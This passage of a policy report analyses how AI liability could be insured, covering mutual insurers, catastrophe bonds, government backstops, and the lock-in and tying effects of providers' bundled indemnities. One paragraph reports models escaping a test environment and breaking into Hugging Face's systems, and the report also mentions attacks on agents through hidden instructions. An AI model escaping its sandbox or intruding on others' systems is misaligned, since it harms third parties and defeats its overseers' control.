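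Trout contrasts this with a broader law requiring many businesses to carry perhaps $100 million of cover for all kinds of AI accidents, which he expects would achieve little. Insurers would probably compete to sell those policies, but they would spread their attention over many small customers and learn about the risk only as claims came in. The largest AI companies would use their captives.

A $2 billion policy would be hard to find. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few of them to offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover at a yearly price of 6–10% of the limit, or $18–30 million for $300 million of cover. He expects the market to fail much above $500 million. He proposes that governments encourage AI companies to form their own mutual insurer, and threaten to impose a joint underwriting association, a pool that insurers must join, if the companies refused.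 The association would probably charge more than a mutual, which returns its surplus to its members.

The earlier example shows how a mutual could save capital. If three providers each have 10,000 customers and the same 1% chance of a defect, and their defects are unrelated, three separate captives would need about $2.1 billion each. A mutual with about $2.3 billion, or roughly $760 million per provider, could cover a year with one defect. Two defects would occur in the same year only about three times in 10,000 years. The saving disappears if one weakness affects all three models, for example because they use the same faulty software or are vulnerable to the same jailbreak.

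A mutual would also give each provider a financial reason to worry about the others' safety. Trout's model is the US nuclear industry, where plant owners have a mutual called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. To buy its policies, an owner must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and recommends changes. The inspections affect premiums. When one plant owner ignored the institute's warnings, the institute shared them with the company's board and the federal regulator, which led to the chief executive's removal.

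*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) proposes an AI mutual that would enforce standards, have members review one another's incidents and pay for shared research. All three writers work at AIUC. Trout states in his longer article, *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), that he did the research for it before he joined AIUC and without its funding.

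AI companies might form a mutual even if they aren't ordered to buy insurance. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal to make them share liability for damage that one of them can't pay for. They would then have a reason to monitor one another, and might form a mutual to protect themselves, as many large US law firms have done despite competing for clients. The leading AI companies can already cooperate to some extent. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch a safety standards body without government oversight by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). But a standards body alone wouldn't make them pay for one another's accidents, and having to pay is the main reason to expect a mutual to be strict.

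### Objections to the mandate

A recent incident shows why someone might want such a law. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The two companies had no contract at the time, so no bundle could have covered the loss. Hugging Face asked for a log of what the models did and $100 million worth of computing power for community defenses. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS described the case. The break-in did no substantial harm, but a similar break-in at a power company might cause some.

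Insurers probably couldn't price such an event. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue from the record of cyber insurance that insurers will struggle to tell safer AI companies from riskier ones. Trout replies that an insurer can still refuse cover until a company adopts certain precautions, and that even a crude price based on a company's size would discourage it from deploying too much too fast. This is a reasonable defense of a weaker version of the mandate, because a company whose premium depends mainly on its size can't save money by being careful.

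A mutual might also share its members' blind spots. If the leading developers are all too optimistic, a mutual that they own and staff with their engineers may be too. Each member would want the others to be careful, but all of them might want low premiums and easy standards. Trout's requirement for a high credit rating would help if the rating company understood the risk well enough to object when the mutual held too little capital.

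Trout worries that effective private rules could give the government less reason to build its own expertise, but he notes that private rules have sometimes led to public ones, as when insurers lobbied for airbags. A more immediate danger is that nobody offers the required cover and the law halts AI development, which Trout calls a "pyrrhic victory". Whether that happened would depend on whether the government had arranged a mutual or a pool before the law took effect.

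CSIS thinks the comparison with nuclear power has limits. The United States has about a hundred commercial reactors, at known sites and under one federal regulator, and an accident happens in one place. A defect in a model could harm thousands of unrelated businesses. This difference matters less for Trout's proposal, which would apply to only a few developers, than for a scheme to protect every business that uses AI. Trout's proposal wouldn't help most of those businesses. Even the example's $2.1 billion loss, made up of 2,080 ordinary claims, would qualify only if the law defined it as a catastrophe.

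### Catastrophe bonds and government backstops

A provider could instead use a catastrophe bond to raise money from investors to cover a disaster. The investors put money into a separate company, which invests it safely, and the provider pays them a yearly return. If a disaster meets the conditions in the contract, the money pays for the damage and the investors lose some or all of it. Trout cites a 2020 report that Google's parent, Alphabet, turned to such bonds for earthquake cover.

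AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests how this might work for AI. It assumes that investors expect to lose an average of 2% of their money a year and want to be paid 10–14%, which covers that loss plus another four to six times that amount. If five AI companies each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could raise about $350–500 million, less than a quarter of what the bad year in the example would require. The money would still be available if a provider went bankrupt, and safer companies would pay less under the proposal.

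The bond contract would have to define what counts as a disaster and triggers payment. Waiting for a court to award damages would be accurate but slow. Using a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to a certain amount of resources, would allow faster payment, but the amount paid might not match the harm. Earthquake bonds also appeal to investors because earthquakes seldom move the stock market. A serious AI disaster probably would, so investors who own technology shares could lose money on both the shares and the bonds.

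Governments have helped cover other risks that private insurers would not bear alone. The United States created a backstop for nuclear accidents in 1957 and one for terrorism in 2002. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar backstop for AI that would pay only after the industry had borne a large share of the loss. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes combining compulsory private insurance, an industry pool for smaller recurring losses and federal reinsurance for the worst events. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes a cheaper first step, in which the federal government would make insurers estimate the cost of severe AI risks, as it already does for hypothetical terrorist attacks.

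A government backstop can weaken safety incentives if companies get it for free or at a flat price. Nuclear operators paid the government a fee based on their plants' maximum power, so they couldn't reduce it by running the plants more carefully. To avoid this, Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes a compulsory fee for each large training run, with higher fees for runs estimated to be riskier. The estimates would come from a survey of experts, including the developers. The government would pay more for answers that were more common than the respondents had predicted, which rewards honesty if most other respondents are honest too. The fees would help fund safety research. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing. Even honest answers would be unreliable if none of the experts knew how likely a disaster was.

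## Switching costs and market power

A provider with enough capital to cover its customers' losses can also use that coverage to retain customers. A customer that leaves has to replace both the model and the coverage, and a rival may be able to match only the model. Changing models is already expensive. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes how a business may have to adapt core parts of its application, test them again and retrain its staff.

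### How cover can hold a customer

Some of the ways a bundle could hold a customer are in the contracts, and others are inferences.

| Possible source of lock-in | What the contracts show | What is inferred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Combining models | OpenAI and Anthropic exclude some claims over combined output | Customers avoid rival models for this reason |
| Filters and tests | Microsoft requires its own filters and a test report | Customers would have to repeat much of this work elsewhere |
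| Certification | Nothing in the providers' terms | A certified agent needs new tests after a change of model |
| Claims history | Anthropic's terms give no right to a claims record | A new insurer would charge more without one |
| Past outputs | Anthropic's indemnity survives the end of the contract | Other kinds of cover may end when the customer leaves |

The exclusions for combined output could discourage a useful precaution. Suppose a retailer has a second company's model check each of its agent's answers for copied text, because a different model may catch what the first one misses. By running this check, the retailer could lose its cover under OpenAI's exclusion, though it would probably keep it under Anthropic's, which is narrower.

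Microsoft's requirements tie only some of a customer's work to one platform. Prompts written to extract protected text can be reused to test any model, but filter settings and past test results don't carry over. This difference matters in the economic model of Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025). *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* studies how open a developer makes its technology. In it, an incumbent restricts openness to stop a deployer from switching, but the deployer is harder to keep if it can apply its experience to another model.

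Certification also makes switching harder. An AIUC-1 certificate applies to an agent as tested, so a vendor that replaces the underlying model would presumably need new tests. If ElevenLabs' platform really does take customers most of the way to certification, those who leave would lose that head start.

A customer's claims history could also be hard to transfer to a new provider or insurer. Many US states require insurers to give business customers a record of their past claims, called a loss run, which a new insurer uses to set its price. A provider's indemnity usually isn't insurance, so these rules probably don't apply to it. A retailer with three years of safe use might be unable to prove it to another provider or insurer, and should ask for a right to its records before signing.

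These costs delay the savings from switching to a cheaper rival. Suppose a rival offers the retailer the same service for $50,000 a year instead of $60,000, and switching costs $20,000. The retailer recovers that cost in two years. If it must also spend $15,000 on new tests and a new certificate, it needs three and a half years, and by then both models will probably be outdated.

### Claims that arrive after the customer leaves

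Suppose the retailer's agent copies a passage in March, the retailer changes providers in June, and the author sues the following January. Under Anthropic's terms, the indemnity survives termination, and later changes to the terms don't apply retroactively. The retailer should still have cover for the March output, as long as it promptly tells Anthropic about the claim and cooperates in the defense. Customers of other providers would need a similar clause to have the same protection.

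A policy from an outside insurer might not pay. Trout distinguishes occurrence policies, which cover incidents during the policy period no matter when the claim is made, from claims-made policies, which cover only claims made during that period or an agreed extension. If the retailer's claims-made policy through its old vendor ended in June, the January lawsuit would come too late. The retailer would need to buy an extension or find a new policy that covers past incidents.

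Anthropic's liability cap could create another gap for losses outside the indemnity. The cap equals the fees paid "in the previous 12 months", and the clause survives termination. The terms don't specify when those 12 months end. If an arbitrator counted back from the date of the claim, a customer that had left more than a year earlier could recover nothing.

A customer that stays also risks the provider changing the deal once leaving has become expensive. Economists call this pattern "invest then harvest", in which a seller offers good terms to attract customers and worse terms later. Anthropic can raise its published prices on 30 days' notice. According to *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), an essay on antitrust and AI, providers that shut out rivals will often do so through worse service or access, as well as through prices. A provider could likewise narrow its cover for future outputs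 without changing its price, as AWS did when it dropped its patent indemnity for media services.

### Advantages of size

A large provider needs less capital per customer to back its coverage. The provider in the earlier captive example has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, it needs about $130 million, or $13,000 per customer, to be almost certain of paying them. A provider with 100 such customers expects one claim a year but could easily get three or four. To be equally safe, it needs about $5 million, or $50,000 per customer. If capital costs 8% a year, the small provider pays roughly $3,000 more per customer each year.

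This advantage nearly disappears when one defect causes many claims. If a defect affects a fifth of each provider's customers, both providers lose an average of about $208,000 per customer that year. Investors may still be more willing to lend to the large provider, though it needs about 100 times as much money.

A large provider also finds rare faults sooner. If a fault appears in one of every 100,000 conversations, a provider that handles a million conversations a day sees it ten times a day, while one that handles 10,000 sees it about once every ten days. This advantage would last even if old loss data quickly become useless, as Trout and colleagues argue, because it comes from current data.

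Self-insurance could widen the gap between large and small companies. Trout warns that letting captives (insurers owned by the companies they cover) satisfy an insurance mandate would leave the rest of the industry "out in the cold". Outside insurers would have fewer customers to spread their costs across, and smaller developers might not find affordable cover.

### Who stands behind open-weight models

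Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so a business that uses one can change hosts without changing models. Amazon (2026) released one such model, Ergo, and compared it with Mistral Large 4 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. On one coding test, Kimi (77.9) and Ergo (74.2) outscored Anthropic's closed model Opus 5.5 (71.3). On Amazon's own software tasks, Opus 5.5 (85.3) outscored Ergo (65.4), Kimi (58.6) and Mistral Large 4 (39.4). An open model can therefore replace a closed one for some jobs but not others.

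An open-weight model that replaces an AI service usually comes without an indemnity. A business that downloads a model has no service contract with the model's developer, and open-weight licenses typically disclaim responsibility for how the model performs. According to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), Amazon did not design or test Ergo for uses that the EU AI Act classifies as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and a company that builds a system for those uses bears the risk alone.

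Renting an open model from a cloud company doesn't necessarily provide indemnity. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* shows that AWS itself sells access to Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models but classifies them as "Third-Party Content". This suggests that AWS's indemnity doesn't cover them, although the page doesn't address this directly. Claude on the same service comes with Anthropic's indemnity. Google's indemnity excludes its partners' models.

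Cloud companies have a commercial reason to cover their own products first. ConductAtlas (2026) records that AWS extended its indemnity in August to Amazon Quick and its two new agents. Amazon's own model, Ergo, came out after AWS's October terms, so customers should check whether AWS has added it to the indemnified services.

An independent host could offer the missing cover, but Ergo's license makes this harder. KIberblick explains that a company offering Ergo to others through an API needs a separate contract with Amazon if it and its affiliates have revenue of at least $20 million a year from all sources. Most hosts with enough money to make a credible promise of cover therefore need Amazon's agreement.

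An outside insurer could cover a business that runs the model itself, but it would get no telemetry from a provider. It would also need to confirm which version the business uses, because altered copies of Ergo with the safeguards removed are already circulating. It might struggle to estimate the copyright risk, because most developers of open-weight models don't fully disclose their training data (Fortune, 2026).

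For an insurer, one clear advantage of self-hosting is that the model changes only if the business changes it. Until then, a test from January still applies in June, and an investigator can replay a failed conversation on an exact copy. But few small retailers could self-host Ergo, since its smallest official version needs at least four Nvidia GB300 chips or eight B200s.

### When tying cover to access pays

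Tying means selling one product only to customers who also take another. Critics of strict rules against tying, many of them at the University of Chicago, argued that a monopolist gains nothing by using tying to take over a second market. The example below, written for this report with invented numbers, illustrates their argument.

A provider's model is worth $100,000 a year to a retailer and costs $40,000 to run. Liability cover is worth another $14,000 to the retailer. An outside insurer sells it for $12,000, which is also what it would cost the provider to supply. Access and cover together are worth $114,000, so if the provider is the only seller of AI, it can charge $102,000 for access alone and the retailer will still pay the insurer $12,000. It can instead charge $114,000 for a bundle and bear the cost of the cover. Its profit is $62,000 either way. If the insurer cut its price to $11,000,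 the provider could charge $103,000 for access and would earn $1,000 more by leaving the cover to the insurer than by bundling.

Whinston (1990), in *Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion*, showed that this argument can fail when companies in the second market need many customers to survive. Suppose a rival's model is worth $90,000 to the retailer, and the rival sells it at its running cost of $40,000. With cover from the insurer, the rival's model leaves the retailer $52,000 better off. The first provider has to match that, so it can charge at most $50,000 for access or $62,000 for the bundle, and it earns $10,000 either way.

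Of 1,000 retailers, 700 use the first provider's model, and the other 300 use the rival's because it suits them better. The insurer earns $2,000 per customer after claims and has fixed costs of $1.5 million a year for testing and staff, so it makes a profit with all 1,000 customers. If the first provider sells only the bundle, the insurer is left with 300 customers. Even if it charged them the full $14,000, it would have only $1.2 million after claims to cover its fixed costs, so it closes.

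Nobody now offers liability coverage to users of the rival's model, so using that model leaves a retailer only $50,000 better off. The first provider can therefore raise the price of its bundle to $64,000.

| Situation | Provider sells | Price | Profit per customer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rival | Access alone | $102,000 | $62,000 |
| No rival | Bundle | $114,000 | $62,000 |
| Rival and insurer both present | Access alone | $50,000 | $10,000 |
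| Rival and insurer both present | Bundle | $62,000 | $10,000 |
| Rival present, insurer gone | Bundle | $64,000 | $12,000 |

Tying liability coverage to its own model earns the provider an extra $1.4 million a year from its 700 customers without making anyone safer. The 300 retailers that use the rival's model lose their coverage.

*Bundling as an Entry Barrier* (Nalebuff, 2004) examines a company that has market power in two products and faces a newcomer with only one. Suppose a retailer values a customer-service agent and a coding agent at $40,000 each. If an incumbent sells them separately for $30,000 each, a newcomer with an equally good coding agent can win the sale at $29,000. The incumbent can make entry harder without cutting its total price by selling the two only together for $60,000. The retailer then gains $20,000 from the bundle, so the newcomer must charge less than $20,000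 to win the sale with a coding agent alone.

Nalebuff's argument applies better to a suite of AI products than to AI bundled with liability coverage, because coverage is worthless to a retailer that has no AI to insure. An indemnity could still strengthen such a suite if it covered a customer's agents only when they all came from one provider.

### Whether AI markets meet the conditions

Whinston's result requires a provider with market power, an insurer that can't survive on the remaining customers, and a tie that the provider can't easily undo. If the tie were easy to undo, the insurer might wait for the provider to abandon it. A rival provider that could supply its own cover would also weaken the strategy.

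Three providers share most of the market for AI access, so no single company has a monopoly. A provider may still have power over its existing customers. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), a formal model with the same main title as the antitrust essay, treats the customer as dependent on one provider, because a product built around one model's features is hard to move to another.

The condition about insurers fits specialists such as Armilla better than Munich Re, which can spread its costs over many other kinds of insurance. The condition about commitment seems only weakly met, because a provider that can change its terms in 30 days can also drop a tie. A tie built into the product's software and billing would be harder to reverse. Tying doesn't yet look like a serious threat to outside insurers, especially as providers' standard terms cover little besides intellectual property. It could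 become one if a leading provider started covering mistakes by AI agents and rivals couldn't match it.

Some evidence also suggests that customers can switch providers. Trout and colleagues report that most application developers keep a backup model from another provider ready to take over. Software that routes requests among several models makes switching easier. Copyright indemnities spread within a few months, which suggests that providers still compete on terms. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, however, finds little market pressure for balanced liability clauses. Both views fit the facts, since providers copied one another's copyright promise but none has added a standard promise to cover false refunds.

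Many customers appear to stay with closed models even when they could save money. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that closed models processed about 80% of the text on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, between May and September 2025. They cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, against $0.23 for open models that achieved about 90% of their performance. The paper attributes the premium to reliability, integration and the cost of switching. But changing models on OpenRouter is fairly easy, so many of these customers may have chosen closed models for their better performance. Fortune reported in July 2026 that Amazon's chief technology officer saw companies shifting to cheaper open models.

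Outside insurance can reduce lock-in because one policy can cover several models. It also helps small vendors match the promises of larger ones, as Trout, Dattani and Kvist argue.

Defects in the underlying model are difficult to insure separately because some insurers exclude them. A large AI provider might be the only company willing to cover them. Customers could therefore find it hardest to leave a bundle that covers these losses.

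### What competition law covers

US courts generally treat tying as unlawful if a seller with market power in one product forces customers to take a separate product and the tie affects a substantial amount of trade. In *Jefferson Parish Hospital v. Hyde* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a market share of about 30% did not by itself prove enough market power. If the three leading AI providers split 80% of the market evenly, each would have about 27%.

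A court would also ask whether customers want cover separately from access. Stand-alone AI policies exist, which suggests that some do. But a copyright indemnity that comes at no extra charge looks more like an ordinary warranty, which is part of the product. Courts may also accept that combining two products has benefits, such as giving the provider a reason to fix its model.

Article 102 of the EU's main treaty prohibits a dominant company from tying products. In its 2007 *Microsoft* judgment on the media player included in Windows, the EU's General Court considered whether the products were separate, whether customers could buy one without the other, and whether the tie restricted competition. This rule wouldn't apply to an AI provider that isn't dominant. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud companies to help customers move to a competitor. It deals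 with data and services, so it probably wouldn't entitle a departing customer to continued liability cover.

The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 exempts the "business of insurance" from US federal antitrust law to the extent that states regulate it, except for boycotts, coercion and intimidation. Trout and colleagues conclude that the act lets insurers pool their claims data, and that the main obstacle to pooling is insurers' reluctance to share with competitors. Courts interpret the exemption narrowly, so an AI provider probably couldn't use it to defend tying AI access to liability coverage just because the coverage is insurance.

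Regulators have discussed bundling AI with other products, but apparently not with liability coverage. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission warned in 2023 that established companies might tie generative AI to their existing products. In July 2025, Italy's competition authority began investigating whether Meta had abused a dominant position by adding its AI assistant to WhatsApp. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) summarizes a 2024 analysis by the European Commission that identified cloud services, partnerships and distribution as possible sources of power. The paper adds that several competing models may depend on the same cloud company, so a customer that changes models may still be subject to that company's terms.

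### Why market power could increase safety effort

Market power can also give an insurer more reason to prevent losses. Suppose research that costs $30 million would reduce claims across the AI industry by $50 million, and every company could use the results. An insurer with 30% of the market would save $15 million, so it wouldn't pay for the research. An insurer with 70% would save $35 million and come out $5 million ahead. The break-even share is 60%.

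Trout explains that competition also weakens prevention because, after an insurer pays to make a customer safer, a competitor that didn't pay for the improvement can offer that customer a lower premium. He cites a study of Swiss housing insurance to support the claim that monopoly insurers invest more in reducing losses. He also points to American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on some compulsory cover and inspects plants extensively. These insurers operate under public rules, so they are weak evidence about what an unregulated AI company would do.

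A negligence rule can reverse this effect, because a higher industry standard would make more of the insurer's customers liable. Trout expects that a monopoly insurer under such a rule would help the worst companies reach the current standard but have little interest in raising it.

A dominant provider also differs from a dominant insurer in that it covers only its own model's users, so it gains from fixing that model whatever its market share. Dominance adds an incentive only for discoveries that rivals could copy, such as a better defense against prompt injection.

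In the model in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), lock-in also gives a vendor less reason to reduce risk, because when switching is expensive, customers who monitor the vendor can do less about the problems they find.

The overall effect depends on which losses the provider covers. Suppose a fault causes $3 million of false refunds a year across a provider's customers and would cost $1 million to fix. A provider that covers those refunds will fix the fault even if no customer can leave. One that doesn't cover them, and earns $20,000 a year from each customer, will pay for the fix only if it would otherwise lose the equivalent of 50 customers for a year. If switching costs keep those customers from leaving, it won't fix the fault. Providers' current indemnities don't cover false refunds, so any lock-in the indemnities create would weaken providers' incentive to prevent those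 refunds.

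## Evidence on whether insurance reduces harm

No published study appears to have measured whether bundled coverage makes AI safer, though a provider that pays for false refunds should have more reason to prevent them. Measuring the effect would require comparing failure rates at similar businesses with and without the coverage, and providers don't publish those rates. No provider's standard terms cover agents' mistakes, so there is also little to study yet.

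The best evidence therefore comes from other kinds of insurance, but much of it doesn't separate the effect of insurance from differences in who is insured. Careful businesses may be more likely to buy insurance, and insurers may turn careless ones away, so insured businesses could have fewer accidents even if insurance changes nobody's behavior. The study of monitored drivers avoided this problem, but all its drivers were insured, so it measured the effect of monitoring, not coverage.

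### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is probably the closest comparison, since it also deals with fast-changing software and many businesses that depend on a few suppliers. Trout and colleagues compared the loss ratios of the 20 largest US cyber insurance groups from 2018 to 2024. The best quarter had loss ratios consistently more than 20% below the market's, and 29% below on average. In 2020, during a surge in ransomware (attacks that lock a company's files until it pays), the gap between the best and worst quarters grew from 53 to 74 percentage points. Trout and colleagues don't think accurate pricing alone can explain such differences, and also credit careful choice of customers, required security measures and advice.

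A lower loss ratio is weak evidence that insurers prevented harm. An insurer that raises its prices by a quarter lowers its loss ratio by a fifth, even if it prevents no attacks. Turning away risky customers also lowers the ratio, but criminals can still attack those customers.

Some of the gap may also be luck. Suppose all 20 groups were equally good, and their loss ratios varied by chance around an average of 50%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The luckiest five would still average about 32%. A turbulent year like 2020 would widen the gap by making every group's results more variable. The evidence would be more convincing if the same insurers had the lowest loss ratios every year. Trout and colleagues note, however, that specialists such as Beazley, which combine insurance with security services, report similarly low ratios.

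Trout and colleagues' other evidence comes from Germany, where insured businesses' cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years while losses across the economy rose by 250%. They attribute the figures to a survey of businesses, but their source, Allianz Commercial's *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025), compares insurance industry figures with the economic impact of cybercrime. The two sets of figures may not cover the same losses, since policies have limits and exclusions.

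Selection could produce this result too. An Allianz executive quoted in the report says companies that buy cyber insurance tend to be aware of risk and willing to invest in security. Insurers can also change which companies they cover. Suppose an insurer covers 50 careful companies that lose $10,000 a year each and 50 careless ones that lose $50,000 each. If it drops half the careless ones, its customers' average loss falls from $30,000 to about $23,300, even though no company has become more careful.

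Even real improvements in security may reduce total harm by less than the fall in insured companies' losses suggests. According to Allianz Commercial, ransomware groups have turned to smaller and less protected companies as large ones have become harder to attack. Attackers who trick AI agents with hidden instructions could do the same. An agent's own mistakes are different, because preventing a mistaken refund at one retailer doesn't cause one at another.

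Insurers can more plausibly claim to limit the damage once an attack begins, because many provide a response team. In an example from Allianz Commercial, an attack on a manufacturer with 2,000 employees costs about €20,000 if someone contains it early and about €20 million if the attacker takes over the whole system. Fast containment could matter just as much for AI. If someone stopped the retailer's agent after 50 false refunds instead of 5,000, the loss would be $5,000 instead of $500,000. A provider that covered those losses would have good reason to watch for repeated false refunds, and could suspend the agent or restore an earlier version of the model.

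Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, argue that cyber insurers have done little to improve security. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security held a meeting on how to expand cyber insurance, hoping that insurers would learn which security measures worked and reward companies for using them. The market grew, but most insurers still set prices by a company's revenue and industry. They relied on questionnaires, which can show whether a company encrypts its data but not whether it does so properly. The surge in ransomware surprised them. In 2022 the government passed a law to collect its own data on attacks.

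Trout replies that cyber insurers have recently improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and generally agree on requiring certain measures, such as a second proof of identity at login. This is a fair correction, but the improvement came nearly two decades after the first policies for data breaches. Neither side compares insured companies with similar uninsured ones, so the effect on security remains unknown. Criminals may also demand more ransoms if they expect cyber insurers to pay, a problem that coverage for AI accidents would mostly avoid.

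### Leaking fuel tanks

The most convincing study is *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011). It examined what happened when Michigan replaced public coverage with private insurance for underground fuel tanks, most of them at gas stations.

In the late 1980s, new federal rules required fuel tank owners to show that they could pay to clean up leaks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana each set up a fund to cover these costs. Owners paid a flat fee, typically about $100 per tank a year in such programs, regardless of the tank's condition, and a gasoline tax paid for the rest. By the mid-1990s, the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its tax, but Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 owners there had to buy private insurance.

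Private insurers charged according to risk. One insurer's prices in 2004 ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A double-walled tank would cost an owner at most about $3,000 extra and save premiums over 30 years with a present value of more than $5,300 at the time of purchase. The riskiest tanks were expensive and sometimes hard to insure. In 1997, one of three insurers declined to cover a typical system from 1975 with bare steel tanks and no protection against corrosion. The other two charged $3,800 and $5,610 for it, compared with $825 and $1,320 for a new fiberglass system.

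After the switch, the share of tanks that leaked fell by more than 20% in Michigan relative to the neighboring states. Yin and colleagues calculate that this prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs. They attribute the improvement to owners closing or replacing risky tanks before they leaked.

Selection can't easily explain this result, because all of Michigan's owners had to switch. Michigan also seems unlikely to have improved anyway, since its tanks were slightly older than its neighbors' and a 1995 study predicted more than 3,000 further claims by the end of 1998. Owners might have hidden leaks to keep their premiums down, but they risked fines of $11,000 a day, and inspectors checked for leaks whenever an owner removed a tank. The main remaining doubt is that only Michigan made the change, so something else that happened there around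 1995 could explain part of the effect.

However, the study compares two kinds of coverage rather than insurance with no insurance, so it supports risk-based pricing more than insurance itself. A provider's indemnity that costs every customer the same resembles the old state fund. In the earlier pricing example, a 20% discount for good safeguards was worth about $7,800 a year. A retailer would pay $5,000 for an approval step that earned this discount, but a flat price would offer no discount for adding it.

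Conditions on coverage can replace discounts, but only if the provider enforces them. Owners covered by the state funds were supposed to meet federal technical standards as a condition of payment. But an official at the US Environmental Protection Agency told Yin and colleagues that states were reluctant to refuse payment when owners broke the rules, because owners and legislators saw payment as an entitlement and someone still had to clean up the pollution. An AI provider might be just as reluctant to refuse a claim from a large customer it wanted to keep.

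Insurance may be especially useful where the company that causes the harm is small. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) finds that fines can fail because small firms that own underground storage tanks escape them by declaring bankruptcy, while insurance can still lead them to take the right amount of care. The same may be true of a start-up that sells AI agents but could not pay damages for the harm they cause.

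### Nuclear power and anesthesia

Nuclear insurers send specialized engineers to inspect plants, and their findings can change premiums by up to about 40%. These insurers also priced the risk fairly well with very little data. According to Trout, by the 1970s they expected about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report estimated one per 20,000 years. A later study found the insurers' estimate was roughly right.

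Trout reports that serious incidents at US nuclear plants have since fallen by more than 90%, while each plant produces more electricity, and he gives insurers much of the credit. But federal regulators also tightened their rules after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, operators gained experience, and every plant owner feared that another accident would turn the public against the whole industry. Without a group of similar uninsured plants to compare, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from insurance. Insurers have also kept more of the risk instead of passing it on to reinsurers, which suggests that they believe the plants have become safer but doesn't show that insurers caused the improvement.

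Anesthesia is an example of insurers learning from claims. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists began collecting confidential records of closed claims to find out what had gone wrong. They used the records to develop safer practices, and doctors who adopted these had their premiums cut by 15–25%. Trout and colleagues report that deaths from anesthesia fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Over the same period, the share of claims that involved death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%.

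Monitors and drugs improved in those decades too, so the claims project can't account for the whole tenfold drop. The share of severe claims could also have fallen because patients filed more claims for minor injuries. Still, the project had a clear way of preventing harm, because pooled claims can reveal patterns that a single hospital sees too few deaths to notice. Each AI provider already sees failures across thousands of customers, so pooling records would help providers most with rare failures and with attacks that work on several companies' models.

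### The dispute over regulation by insurance

Legal scholars disagree about how often insurers can do a regulator's job. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made the optimistic case in 2012, and Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz set out its limits in 2022. In Trout's summary, Ben-Shahar and Logue compare insurers to regulators, because insurers set standards and monitor behavior, and to courts, because insurers investigate accidents and decide who caused them. Optimists can point to insurers that enforce safety codes, audit their customers, pay for research and lobby for stricter laws.

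Abraham and Schwarcz point to insurers that underpriced their policies to win customers, and to others that encouraged policyholders to complete checklists or hide information instead of preventing accidents. Competition makes such failures more likely, because rivals can copy an insurer's safety research and strict rules may drive customers away. An insurer that gives safety advice may also be liable if the advice is bad.

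Both sides accept that insurers sometimes reduce harm and that companies buy insurance partly for the advice that comes with it. They disagree about how often companies cause less harm with insurance than they would if they faced liability alone. None of the evidence above tests this directly. The cyber figures compare insurers with one another or insured companies with the whole economy, the fuel tank study compares two kinds of coverage, and the nuclear and anesthesia figures compare one period with another.

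The skeptics seem to be right about ordinary competitive markets, where the long delay in cyber insurance is hard to explain if insurers are naturally good regulators. Their case is weaker for mutuals, and Trout notes that even Abraham and Schwarcz largely accept that mutuals can regulate their members. Abraham and Sharkey have since predicted that AI insurance will become a thriving business. This is consistent with Abraham's earlier doubts, because an insurance market can be profitable without making anyone safer.

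### Conditions for success and how AI bundles compare

The successful cases have several features in common, although only nuclear power clearly has all of them.

| Condition | Earlier cases | AI bundles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precautions that an insurer can measure | Tank walls and age, nuclear inspections, anesthesia practices | Providers can see customers' settings, but nobody has shown which ones reduce losses |
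| Losses large enough to justify the effort | Nuclear accidents above all | Small for most customers, large for a provider that covers thousands |
| A specialized insurer, or one that its policyholders own | Nuclear power and anesthesia, but not fuel tanks | Some specialists, but no mutual |
| Clear liability | Fuel tanks and nuclear power, less so anesthesia | Unsettled in law, though a contract can make it clear |

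Precautions for AI go out of date much faster than fuel tanks do. A double-walled tank came with a 30-year warranty against corrosion, while a filter that works on one AI model may fail on the next. But insurers could also learn faster. Trout and colleagues estimate that AI developers take about eight months to build a system, release it and learn from its use, compared with about ten years for cars and 50 for nuclear plants. The shorter cycle only helps if companies share what they learn from failures.

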